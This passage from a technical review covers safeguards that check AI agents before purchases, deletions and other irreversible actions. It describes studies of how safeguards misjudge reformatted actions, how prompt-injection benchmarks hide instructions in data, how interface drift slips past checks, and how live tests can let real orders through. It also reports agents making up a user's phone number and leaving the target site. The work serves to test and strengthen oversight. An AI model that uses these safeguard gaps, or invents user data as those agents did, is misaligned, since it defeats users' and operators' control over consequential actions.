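Shell:   execute_bash    {"command": "reserve_hotel --hotel Riverside"}
```

The researchers took 1,938 labelled steps from the benchmarks AgentDojo, where attackers hide malicious instructions in data that the agent reads, and AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be harmful. A program rewrote each step in Python and shell form, then converted it back to check that the tool and values were unchanged. The user's request and the earlier steps stayed the same, so the original label still applied. The researchers never executed the calls.

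Some models give different answers when the same input is repeated, and the Python and shell forms also needed an extra tool definition. To separate these effects from the effect of the format, the researchers added two placebo controls. One adds a space to the end of the action, and the other adds a Python tool definition to the tool list without changing the action. They then measured how much more often a safeguard changed its verdict when the format changed than under the matching placebo.

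They tested eleven safeguards, including five models specialised for checking agents. The table gives AgentDojo results for those five and for two frontier models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The changes are in percentage points.

| Safeguard | False-alarm rate with JSON | Change in false-alarm rate, shell form | Change in miss rate, shell form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
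| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | −6.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | −6.2 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | −34.9 |

Neither frontier model's error rates changed by more than 3.4 points on either benchmark. The largest change was in Gemini's false-alarm rate on AgentHarm. Stable error rates were not always low, though, and Gemini missed 17% of the unsafe AgentHarm steps in the original format.

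Shell commands raised the false-alarm rates of four specialised models by 21 to 47 points. The models became stricter, so none of them missed more unsafe steps, but TS-Guard became worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe steps it stops and the share of safe steps it allows, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. On another 4,826 steps from TS-Guard's home benchmark, its false-alarm rate rose by 38 points. Python code had a smaller effect than shell commands on all four models.

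AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron judge whole runs or plans, so the researchers had to adapt them to single steps, which may explain their high starting error rates. TS-Guard and StepGuard both judge single steps and were trained on JSON, yet only TS-Guard's results shifted. StepGuard's stability may come from its training, which paired different actions in the same context, but five models are too few to show which property matters.

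An unchanged error rate can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick, an open general-purpose model, changed its verdict on about 3% more steps than under the placebo. The changes largely cancelled out, so its overall error rates barely moved.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test surface-level rules. A rule that blocks the tool `reserve_hotel` by name would miss the shell version, where the tool is called `execute_bash`.

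### How the agent's explanation influences the verdict

Each step also contained the agent's rationale, a short explanation of its next action. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed it, most safeguards that normally read it changed some verdicts, but in different directions. Claude's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points because the rationale there repeats the attacker's instruction, while AgentDoG's rose by 11.9 points.

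A further test hid the user's request from Gemini. Removing the rationale as well made Gemini miss 4.4 points more of the unsafe AgentHarm steps, which did not happen when the request was included. Gemini had apparently been using the rationale to infer what the user wanted, though the test covered only this model.

This dependence could matter after a redesign, because an agent bases its rationale on its reading of the page. If it mistakes a one-click purchase button for a link to the order summary, it may write that it is going to review the order. A safeguard that relies on that explanation could repeat the mistake. Giving the safeguard the user's request and the page itself reduces the dependence, but the agent and the safeguard could still both misread the button.

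### Why a new format is only a stand-in for drift

Some real changes do resemble this experiment. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* explains that agents in Chrome 153 must pass a tool's arguments as a JSON string. Chrome plans to accept structured objects and deprecate the strings in version 155. The purchase stays the same, but a safeguard that reads the arguments will have to handle a new format.

Most interface drift changes more than the form. A shop may rename the tool, add another route or change what the action does. The experiment kept the tool's name, the values and the effect fixed, and used one tidy style for each format. A frontier model's error rate could therefore move by more than the 3.4-point limit after a redesign, and the 21 to 47 points don't predict how often an ordinary redesign would cause false alarms.

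In this experiment, a 40-line program removes the shift completely by converting the Python or shell version back to the original JSON before the safeguard reads it. This works because the researchers generated the new versions with a program whose conversions can be reversed. It wouldn't work for arbitrary code that an agent writes, and no parser can recover the old meaning of a button that now does something else.

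### Rules about effects

Developers can also write exact rules about what an action would do instead of what it is called. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call against such rules, which are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

An adapter, a program specific to each service, first reads trusted facts from the service's own records, such as who owns an order. LeanGuard then applies this test:

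allow = (a permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no needed fact is missing or malformed)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In the checkout example, a permit might cover placing an order, and a requirement might be that the user has confirmed this exact order. The confirmation covers one action with specific arguments and one state of the records, and the agent can use it only once. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

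This design makes some silent changes visible. If a shop renames its ordering tool or adds a one-click tool, no permit covers the new name, so LeanGuard denies the call. LeanGuard also denies the call if a field that a rule needs disappears, whereas the surface-level rule in an earlier section stopped triggering.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision always matches the formal meaning of the policy. They tested the program with five small and medium-sized open models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when the agent received an explanation of each denial, a difference that could be due to chance.

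The proof doesn't show that the policy is complete or that the facts are true. A language model drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench from written policies, and people corrected them. A judge model still found apparent violations in 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations, compared with 9.7% without LeanGuard. Some of these were the judge's errors, but others involved requirements the formal rules left out or confirmations the system had recorded wrongly.

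The guarantee also depends on the adapter reporting the service's state faithfully and on every important call passing through LeanGuard. In another set of tests, people had reviewed a description of each tool's effects in advance. If a provider changes a tool's effect and nobody updates that description, LeanGuard will apply the policy correctly, but to the outdated description.

### Actions that the website declares

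A website can make intent easier to judge by declaring its actions. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page register tools with the browser, each with a description and a schema. An agent can then call a tool such as `complete_checkout` instead of working out which button places the order.

Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) argues that clicking through a page doesn't provide the structured agreement many checkouts need when a merchant requires the buyer's consent before a purchase. In Shopify's test, agents using WebMCP completed all 60 checkouts, compared with 56 of 60 for agents that operated the page. The difference of four could be due to chance, and the test didn't measure whether the agents asked before paying.

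Shopify's checkout combines restrictions on the agent with an instruction to its developer. According to *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026), an agent can't enter a new credit card or change the items once it reaches checkout. The shopper must complete any security check the bank requires. Before placing an order, the agent must show the shopper the order and total and get permission. Shopify gives this last requirement to agent developers, so it depends on the agent following it, unlike the limits on items and cards.

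These tools are themselves an example of a new route. The tools listed in Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* in August 2026 let an agent search, fill a cart and go to checkout, but could not place an order. On 28 September, as McSaveney reports, Shopify added tools that could. According to its announcement, they "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration". If a developer had tested an agent in August and concluded that none of these tools could make a purchase, that conclusion would have been correct at the time but wrong by the end of September.

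Rules that match tool names would have needed other updates too. The August list included `search_shop_policies_and_faqs`, but Shopify's later documentation instead lists `ask_business` for the same kind of question. The available tools also change as the shopper moves between the store and the checkout, so Shopify tells agents to refresh their tool list.

Even when a tool's name stays the same, it isn't enough to identify what the tool does. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* describes two tools called `complete_checkout`, one for agents that run on a server and one for agents in the buyer's browser. The server version finalises a checkout after the buyer has paid on the shop's website, while the browser version places the order itself. A rule that allows `complete_checkout` because the server version is harmless would also allow the browser version.

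Checks by a language model can have the same weakness. Google (2026) suggests using a critic model, like the one in Chrome's agent, to compare the user's request with a tool's name and arguments before the call runs. InfoQ (2026) describes a read-only hint, like MCP's, that helps an agent decide when to skip human confirmation. If the site mislabels a tool, or later changes the tool but not the hint, the agent may skip a necessary confirmation.

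### Why neither approach detects a hidden change

Zheng and colleagues express an intent-level safeguard as a function:

*f*(*S*, *A*, *R*) → *y*

The safeguard chooses a risk level based on the state of the page, the proposed action and the definition of the risk levels. If a shop changes only the code behind a button, these inputs stay the same, so any change in the safeguard's verdict is random. A better model would have the same limit. The same argument applies to a surface-level rule, which uses even less information, and to the database tool in an earlier section whose read-only mode worked in one version but not another.

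Zheng and colleagues suggest giving safeguards a better model of how websites respond to actions. That could correct a misreading of "Checkout", but a model that learned from the old site would keep predicting the old effect after the site changed.

Declared actions leave the same gap. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from the web standards body, lists misrepresentation of intent as a concern. A site can misrepresent an action unintentionally by updating the action's code but not its description. InfoQ gives the example of a refund tool with an outdated policy, which lets an agent carry out the wrong action without any error. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Jones (2025) called for a separate layer that tests intent against results. Such a check could catch a changed effect, but on a live purchase it would do so only after the agent had spent the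 money.

### How false alarms can lead to a weaker safeguard

The false alarms in ToolRosetta matter to operators even though the stricter safeguards didn't miss more unsafe steps. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless steps a day, TS-Guard's false-alarm rates on AgentDojo imply about 78 needless stops with JSON and about 290 with shell commands.

Because the change of format made the safeguard stricter, the operator might exempt shell commands from the check. TS-Guard missed about 5% of the unsafe steps in shell form, and the exemption would raise that to 100%. Neither ToolRosetta nor WebGuard measured how operators react, but in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, people who had already seen more prompts refused a dangerous command less often.

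Some safeguards are easy for users to loosen. In WebGuard's proposed set-up, users choose whether the safeguard interrupts them for both low-risk and high-risk actions or only for high-risk ones. If a site redesign triggers many prompts, a user may switch to high-risk only. The safeguard would then let through any serious action that the model wrongly rates as low-risk, which the earlier setting would have stopped.

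The need to get work done can have the same effect, as LeanGuard shows. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the test session had no permission to change anything, and the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. An operator who wanted those tasks done would have to grant some of the missing permissions, and the 5.9% rate would no longer apply to the system in use. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only test overstates the protection a more permissive policy would give.

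Explaining a denial to the agent can reduce this pressure without loosening the rules. In the τ²-bench tests, agents that were told which rule they had broken and given a hint made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for agents told only that the call hadn't run. The agents given explanations later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of their denied actions, compared with 5.5% for the others.

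If false alarms rise suddenly, an operator should look for a change in the interface or format before relaxing the safeguard. For TS-Guard, the parser would have removed the extra false alarms and left the check in place.

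## How can a change be detected before an agent acts on it?

A safeguard can't respond to a change that doesn't alter anything it reads, so developers also need to check the service itself. Four common methods are hashing definitions, comparing schemas, contract testing and synthetic monitoring. The studies below measured whether a check detected a change in a tool or in an agent's instructions, but none of them tested a safeguard.

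Suppose an agent has a tool called `delete_file` with an optional field, `permanent`. The field defaults to `false`, so a call that omits it moves the file to a trash folder. The safeguard prompts the user only before calls that set `permanent: true`. If the provider then changes the default to `true`, calls that omit the field will delete files permanently without a prompt.

### Hashing a definition

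Because even a one-letter edit to a text changes its hash, developers can use hashes to pin a tool, so that the agent can use only the exact definition they tested. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for a software library, describes the steps:

1. Before release, fetch each tool's schema and put its fields in a standard order, so that reordering them doesn't count as a change.
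2. Compute a hash of the result and store it.
3. While the agent is in use, fetch the schema again and compute a new hash.
4. Block the tool if the hashes differ.

If the provider declares the new default for `permanent` in the schema, the hash changes and sets off an alert. The alert doesn't show what changed, though, and a corrected spelling in a hashed description would set off the same alert.

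The result also depends on which text goes into the hash. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 tried eight changes to tool definitions. Hashing what the approval dialog displayed caught one of them, while hashing the raw definition caught seven. Microsoft's scripting tool GenAIScript lets users pin a server's whole list of tools, which also catches a new tool that offers another route to the same action. The definitions have to come from the running server because the official MCP registry doesn't store them, which is also why Kraishan had to recover 69,027 tool declarations from source code.

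Applications typically don't fetch and verify a tool's definition again once the user has approved the tool, according to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools. MCP-Scan, a security scanner from Invariant Labs, includes tool pinning, which detects changes to a tool's definition. Its package now installs a successor called Snyk Agent Scan, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*.

Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a step beyond pinning, which is to give the model a fixed copy of the tool definitions so that the provider can't change the model's instructions without warning. But if the server's default changes, the model keeps reading the old one, much as in the GitHub example in which a private repository became public. A developer who uses a fixed copy should therefore keep comparing it with the server's current definitions.

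### Comparing schemas between versions

A schema comparison shows what changed. The open-source program oasdiff compares two OpenAPI descriptions of an API:

1. Save the provider's description when the safeguard passes its test.
2. Fetch the current description at regular intervals.
3. Run the program on the two files.
4. Check whether any change it lists could affect an irreversible action.

The program's `breaking` command lists breaking changes, and its `changelog` command lists all important changes. A safeguard's developer needs the `changelog` list. According to pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026), which documents the comparison code, the program can report new optional fields and defaults that a provider has changed, added or removed. For `delete_file`, it would report that the default of `permanent` had changed from `false` to `true`.

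Comparison tools and guides differ on how serious a new default is. API Evangelist's *What counts as a breaking change?* classes it as breaking, while the tool documented by erraggy classes it as needing only a minor version. The documentation of swagger-spec-compatibility, another comparison tool, suggests adding a new field as optional with a default instead of making it required, so that old requests stay valid. This is sensible advice for keeping programs running, but it turns a change that would have caused an error into a silent one.

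Developers can set stricter rules. pb33f's *Configuring breaking changes* explains how to make a comparison tool treat edits to particular items, including defaults and descriptions, as breaking. SchemaCaps, covered earlier, instead requires new approval only when a field could take a new value.

Schema comparison needs only an accurate API description published by the provider. It can't detect a change to a default that exists only in the server's code, and it can't be used on an ordinary checkout page, which has no schema.

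### Contract testing

In contract testing, the developer of a program that calls a service (the consumer) writes down what the program expects, and the service's own team (the provider) checks that the service still meets those expectations. Pact is a widely used tool for this. For `delete_file`, the steps would be:

1. The consumer's developer writes a test that deletes a file without setting `permanent` and expects the response to contain `restorable: true`.
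2. Pact saves the request and the expected response as a contract.
3. The provider's team runs the request against the new version of its service.
4. If the response doesn't match, the team finds out before releasing that version.

*Pact Testing*, from a UK government manual, gives the example of a provider that removes a response field without knowing that a consumer uses it. A contract covering the "recurring" field could protect the safeguard described in an earlier section, which asks the user only when it finds that field.

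Pact checks the content and format of messages, not their side effects. If the service deleted the file permanently but still returned `restorable: true`, the test would pass. A new optional field would usually pass too, because Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* advises developers to make tests as loose as possible while still catching incompatible changes.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Pact advises against using it when the provider's team won't use it too, or for a public API whose consumers can't be identified individually. If the provider won't run the contract, the developer of a shopping agent can still send its requests to the live shop, but this is in practice a form of synthetic monitoring and detects a change only after its release. An outside developer also has to create the test data through the same API that the test is checking, which makes the tests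 slower and more fragile.

### Synthetic monitoring

Synthetic monitoring runs a scripted session on the live service at regular intervals. Developers can write the script with an ordinary web testing tool such as Playwright:

1. Choose a task with a known result and a test account in which it does no harm.
2. Run the script and record the result.
3. Repeat it on a schedule, ignoring details that normally vary, such as timestamps.
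4. Send an alert if the result changes.

For the deletion tool, the script could create a file, delete it without setting `permanent`, and try to restore it. This would detect the new default even if the provider never declared it, because the script checks what happened to the file.

The script can't protect the agent between runs. If an agent makes 1,000 deletions a month and the script runs once a day, the agent will make about 17 deletions on average between a change and the next run. The script also covers only the steps its developer thought to include.

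### How ProbeID checks a tool's responses

ProbeID, the method proposed by Chen and colleagues, checks a tool when the agent is about to use it instead of on a schedule:

1. When the developer first accepts a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the tool's responses.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID sends it a secret random selection of these probes.
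3. It removes details such as timestamps and scores the difference between each new response and the stored one from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different).
4. It accepts the tool if the average difference is small enough. Otherwise it withholds approval, and the application can ask a person.

With *m* probes and a 5% error level, ProbeID accepts a tool if:

average difference ≤ the tool's normal variation + √(ln 40 / 2*m*)

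The last term allows for chance in the selection of probes. It is 0.06 with 512 probes, 0.24 with 32 and 1.36 with one. Since the average difference can't exceed 1, the rule can never reject a tool with only one probe.

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some tools with versions that returned wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so a developer watching only task success would not have noticed the wrong values.

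All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never reached the altered function. One did calculations on stored tables of numbers, but the probes used the names of tables that didn't exist, so the original and the replacement returned the same error. More probes of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the change.

ProbeID raised no false alarms in 269 checks of the genuine tools, but each check took about 500 calls. A simpler rule, which used at most 32 probes and counted how many responses matched exactly, did about as well with a fifteenth of the calls.

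### What changed in 77 days

In the eleven-week experiment described earlier, seven of 59 tools began to respond differently while every recorded server version stayed the same. The table lists the changes.

| Tools | What changed | Difference from the first responses | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | readings and forecasts | steady for one tool, up and down for two | data |
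| One tool that recommends Amazon documentation | the recommendations | 0.10 after a day, 1.00 from day 55 | unclear |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | the wording of errors for invalid input | 0.80 to 1.00 after a reinstall, then steady | behaviour |

The weather tools worked as before, but their output changed with the weather. The error messages changed because the developers hadn't specified an exact version of a library the servers relied on, so reinstalling the same server version brought in a different version of the library. The researchers traced the Amazon tool's change to the service it queries but found no specific cause. Two other tools on the same server didn't change.

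The timing of a change can suggest its type. Here the reinstall caused a single jump, while two of the weather tools kept fluctuating. Developers can also choose probes whose correct answer shouldn't depend on current data, such as whether a deleted test file is still in the trash.

By day 77, the comparison had flagged ten tools, three of them wrongly. Two of the three had never worked in the test setup and were flagged because they failed with a different error. The third reported an extra folder because someone had renamed something on the researchers' computer. After the first day, counting every difference as a change would have flagged 12 tools, six of which were within their normal variation.

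It also missed changes with a fixed acceptance rule. Using exact matching and at most 32 probes per tool, the rule rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had a single stored probe, so it could not have rejected them. The fourth normally varied too much for the rule to detect the change.

Tools that change data need a copy that testers can reset before each run. On such copies, ProbeID recognised two faulty replacements in all 30 trials of each. One had stopped overwriting existing entries, and the other accepted invalid login tokens. ProbeID would miss a tool that gave normal responses while secretly sending the user's data elsewhere.

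### Checking only what an agent relies on

Developers can reduce false alarms by checking only the details that matter to a task. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this on skills, which are reusable written instructions that an agent follows for jobs such as deploying software. The paper's system, SkillGuard, finds every web address, version number and setting in a skill, uses a language model to judge which ones the skill depends on, and checks only those. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment.

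A method that checked every detail had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a relevant change. Many of these cases were easy, since 49 had no change and 300 differed only in formatting. The other 250 contained a harmless change to a real value.

The table shows the results by type of change for the language model that performed best.

| Type of change | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
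|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move to a new API | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Required software package | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Deprecation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Authentication | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema | 5 | 3 | 2 |

SkillGuard detected 32 of 42 changes (76%) overall, but only 24% with the weakest model. There were too few changes of each type to rank the types reliably by detection rate. For authentication, it detected two of three changes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 94%.

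Authentication changes are hard to repair because a skill may need a new login procedure, not just a new value. Neither SkillGuard nor a method given a full description of each change repaired any of the three. SkillGuard also missed five of the 14 configuration and schema changes, which may matter more for a safeguard than changes to web addresses.

Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without telling it what had changed. It found 12 of the 22 outdated skills and flagged two of the 27 that the researchers had labelled current. A later review concluded that those two were outdated as well.

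A developer could make a similar list of what a safeguard relies on, including button labels, fields and defaults. The list wouldn't cover a new payment route that the developer didn't know about.

### What each method can detect

The table applies the four methods to six kinds of change. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, not measured rates.

| Change | Hashing | Schema comparison | Contract testing | Synthetic monitoring |
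|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button gets a new label | detects it if the hash covers the page | misses | misses | detects it if the script looks for the label |
| The layout changes without affecting the safeguard | false alarm if the hash covers the page | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm if the script's locator breaks |
| A tool gains an optional field | detects | detects | usually misses | misses unless the script uses the field |
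| A declared default changes | detects | detects | detects it if the response shows the effect | detects it if the script leaves the field out and checks the effect |
| Behaviour changes under the same schema | misses | misses | detects it if a tested response changes | detects it if the script triggers and checks it |
| A few users get a different version | misses unless the check receives that version | misses unless the check receives that version | misses unless the provider tests that version | misses unless the test account gets that version |

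Hashing whole web pages would cause many false alarms, because pages often change in small ways. Hashing only the final button's label and role would cause fewer, but it would miss a new button elsewhere on the page.

None of the methods reliably detects a variant that only a few users see. It helps to compare the page in the user's own session with the tested page just before an irreversible action, because this checks the version the agent is about to use.

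### What to do after an alert

The response to a change should depend on how much harm the changed action could do and whether anyone knows its new effect. If a tool can pay, send or delete and its new effect is unknown, the application should suspend that action and block other routes the agent might try instead.

Asking the user makes sense when the developer can explain the change. For example, a prompt could read, "Deleted files used to go to the trash. This file will be deleted permanently." A user who is told only that a schema has changed doesn't have enough information to decide. Asking about every small change would also add to the many prompts that users already approve almost automatically.

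The agent can keep running under a limit when the change seems harmless and the possible loss is small. For example, if the card issuer enforces a cap of $50 a day and the developer needs two days to investigate, the agent can lose at most $100. A limit on the number of deletions gives less protection, since a single deletion could destroy the only copy of an important file.

DataStax tells its developers to investigate an unexpected change to a tool definition before trusting the new version. If the developers made the change on purpose, they store the new hash, and a reviewer sees which definitions changed. If another company made the change, the developers should retest the safeguard before storing the new hash. Storing it first will stop the alerts even though nobody has tested the safeguard on the new version.

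## How can safeguards against irreversible actions be tested on live services without harm?

A live test has to bring an agent to the point where it could pay, send or delete something, so it can do real harm if the safeguard fails. One way to prevent this is to let the agent work on the real site and block only its last request. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. The benchmark measures whether agents complete tasks, so it needs some changes before it can test a safeguard.

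### How ClawBench blocks the last request

1. A person completes the task in a recording browser and identifies the terminal request, which is the network request that commits the action. The person notes its URL pattern, its method (a label such as POST, which usually marks a request that sends data) and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent attempts the task in a fresh browser, using a made-up identity and a disposable email address.
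3. Software watches every request the browser sends. Page loads, searches and logins reach the real site as usual.
4. If a request matches the pattern and method, the software saves a copy, blocks the request before it reaches the server and stops the agent.
5. A language model compares the agent's recording with the person's and decides whether the agent passed.

The software blocked the final request in all of the human reference runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. But people had used those same runs to identify which requests to block, so the result shows only that the block works on known routes, and an agent may take a different one.

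The block can't work on some tasks. According to the documentation for NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, tasks behind a payment wall use a pattern that deliberately matches nothing. One such task asks the agent to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats, and the only protection against a real order is that the agent has no valid card.

Zhang and colleagues left out tasks where blocking a single request can't prevent the harm, such as chains of irreversible steps (an agent might cancel one booking before making another) and changes to account settings that no single request commits. They also left out paid subscriptions, payments with no safe point to block, and sites that require a code sent by phone or an identity document. A safeguard could therefore do well on every ClawBench task without its developer learning how it handles these cases.

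Blocking a request can show whether a safeguard acted in time, but it also hides what the request would have done. If a service starts making deletions permanent by default, the request to delete may look the same as before, so a test that blocks it could miss the change.

### Scoring the safeguard instead of the task

ClawBench normally fails an agent that stops before the terminal request, but stopping there can be the right result for a safeguard that should ask the user first. Six of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested often reached the final confirmation step without committing. However, an agent may stop without having decided to. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its basket correctly, but the recording ended while the model was typing the street address.

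A developer can use ClawBench's browser but change what it records. A script simulates the user, answers the agent's questions and logs when each one was asked. The test result then depends on whether the safeguard acted before the software captured the final request.

| What happens | ClawBench | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks, the user agrees, and the software captures the right order | pass | correct |
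| The software captures the right order, and the agent never asked | pass | miss |
| The agent asks, the user refuses, and the agent stops | fail | correct |
| The agent asks, the user refuses, and the software captures the order anyway | pass | miss |
| A login page stops the agent | usually fail | no test |

The captured request contains the order details, so the tester can compare them with what the agent told the user. This comparison matters because an agent may add something the user never supplied. In one run that the judge passed, Sonnet 4.6 made up a phone number for a charity's form.

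The software can capture requests that an agent sends before it tries to place an order. In the Soko Glam run, it captured a draft checkout request with no street address, city or phone number. A tester who counted every captured request the agent sent without first asking the user as a safeguard failure would have blamed the safeguard for a purchase the agent hadn't yet tried to make.

Task scores also don't reliably show how many runs tested the safeguard. Of the 1,224 agent runs, 215 passed, but only 111 led to a blocked request, so at least 104 passed without a blocked request. This was possible because the judge could also accept a run that an obstacle had stopped at a permitted point.

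How many runs reach the terminal request depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. Sonnet 4.6 had the best score in the April 2026 paper, 33.3%. With a different harness, it completed 56.9% of the same tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 61.4%, according to a later version of the documentation, TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench*. On a second set of 130 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the terminal request in 71 runs (54.6%). Its requests met the instructions in 44.6% of runs by a lenient standard and 24.6% by a strict one. These results date from mid-2026, and newer models have since surpassed them all.

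On the same 130 tasks, the model GLM-5.1 reached the terminal request in 48.5% of runs with one harness and in none with another. A developer who used only the second harness would have recorded no misses, however bad the safeguard was. Even if a safeguard acted correctly in 71 out of 71 runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### How a changed checkout can let a real order through

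ClawBench's block is itself a surface-level rule. On the scheduling site Doodle, for example, it matches a POST request to a path ending in `scheduling/scheduling-attempts`. If Doodle moved that endpoint to a new path, the block would not match the request, and the site would create a real poll.

The same redesign can make both the block and the safeguard fail. Suppose a developer runs 100 test purchases on the shop from the first section after it has added the one-click button. The block recognizes only the old order request, and a simulated user refuses every purchase when asked. In the 20 runs that use the new button, the safeguard asks for confirmation eight times and fails to ask 12 times, so the shop receives 12 real orders. Because the block captures none of these orders, the developer may assume that those 12 runs never reached the payment step. The reported miss rate would then be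 about 1%, when the true rate is 12.8%.

The simplest protection is for a person to repeat the reference run just before the test and check that the terminal request is still the same. In ClawBench, people took a median of about four and a half minutes per task. But a repeat run checks only the version of the site that the person sees.

A stricter option is to block every write (a request that could change data on the server) that the tester doesn't recognise. A new order request would then fail safely, but many other requests would fail too. Apart from the terminal requests, the agents in ClawBench sent 177,687 requests with methods normally used for writes, or about 145 per run. Zhang and colleagues found that 57.1% of these were for tracking and advertising, which a tester could probably block without affecting the checkout. Another 41.5% were security challenges and requests that only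 read data, and many pages won't work without them. Logins, basket updates and form checks made up about 1%.

A tester could put the necessary requests on an allowlist. But some sites use the same URL for reads and orders, so the list would also have to cover the content of requests. After a redesign, the list would block new harmless requests and stop the test until someone updated the list.

Holding only requests that contain words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" would be less disruptive. There were 464 of these, fewer than one for every two runs, and none committed an irreversible action. But an order request can easily lack such words, and Doodle's `scheduling-attempts`, for example, contains none of those three.

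An account with no payment method protects against card purchases by any route, including routes the tester doesn't know about. It doesn't stop an agent from sending a message or deleting a file. It also makes the test less realistic, because a shop may hide its one-click purchase button from customers without a saved card, or require a card before showing the final page. A card with a low limit enforced by the issuer keeps more of the real checkout but risks a small loss.

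Agents may also leave the site. In one ClawBench run, an agent that was supposed to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow ended up writing a contact message on another rental site. A block written for Zillow wouldn't stop that message. The tester can restrict the browser to the task's own site, but many checkouts load payment forms or bank verification steps from other companies, so the browser must be able to reach those companies' sites too.

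ClawBench denies agents the commands that could send requests outside the browser. If an agent calls APIs or MCP tools directly, the block must be somewhere else, such as in a gateway that all its calls pass through.

### Test modes, real orders and parallel running

Developers can limit the harm from a test in several other ways. The entries in this table are based on how each method works, not on measured results.

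| Method | How it limits harm | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's test mode | Payments in a separate environment move no money | The live site, with its experiments, bot defences and settings |
| Dry-run option | The service checks a call without carrying it out | The final effect, and any route without this option |
| Dedicated account | Only the tester's own data is at risk | Versions that other users see, and actions that affect other people |
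| Cancellable low-value transaction | The tester cancels it in time | Large payments and actions that nobody can cancel |
| Parallel running | The new safeguard only records its verdicts on real actions, while the existing one stays in charge | How agents and users respond when the new safeguard steps in |

A test mode suits an agent that calls an API. Visa, for example, has a test environment for payments by AI agents, and more than 30 partners were building in it by the end of 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Visa signals AI checkout could soon go mainstream* (2025). An ordinary online shop usually has no test checkout for visitors. A provider may also update its test and live systems at different times, so a developer should check that both have the same versions, schemas and defaults.

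A dry run is safe only if the provider's dry-run option works. If it failed, as DBHub's read-only mode did in one version, the test itself would cause harm. Developers should first try the option on disposable data and repeat this check after each update.

A tester may need to make a real transaction to see an action's final effect. The tester can order something cheap, cancel it and check the refund. But the shop may change its cancellation terms, and a small order may not trigger the checks that apply to a large one, such as the bank asking for a code. Cancelling also doesn't undo everything. A shop may already have packed the order, and a hotel may have turned away another guest before the booking was cancelled.

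Parallel running tests a safeguard on the versions of a site that real users see. In the earlier example of a one-click button that only 5% of users have, a new safeguard running in parallel would fail to flag about 30 purchases a month. The developer can find these by comparing the purchases the safeguard flagged with the orders that went through, without opening 59 test accounts.

This works well for purchases because an order confirmation shows afterwards what happened. It works less well for rare actions or for harm that nobody notices. Harmful actions that the existing safeguard misses still affect users during the test. The records may contain addresses and private messages, so the developer needs a proper basis for keeping them.

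### What Visa's shopping test bought

In a test published in November, Visa (2026) had 22 models attempt 15 shopping scenarios three times each. The models passed 57.2% of the 990 runs, and 54% of the failed runs (about 230) still ended in a purchase. This result may not directly measure unwanted purchases.

But the models didn't check out or pay, so "purchase" here means a decision to buy. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the shopper was another AI agent. A model passed only if it discovered all of the shopper's requirements and then made the right decision about whether to buy. In some of the 230 purchases, the model may therefore have chosen a suitable product without asking enough questions. The 54% is a rate of poor shopping decisions, not a safeguard's miss rate.

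In December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases initiated by agents on live systems, with the agents working within set controls, according to BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*. This shows that companies can arrange real transactions together, but a count of completed transactions doesn't provide a miss rate.

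### Limits on using other companies' services

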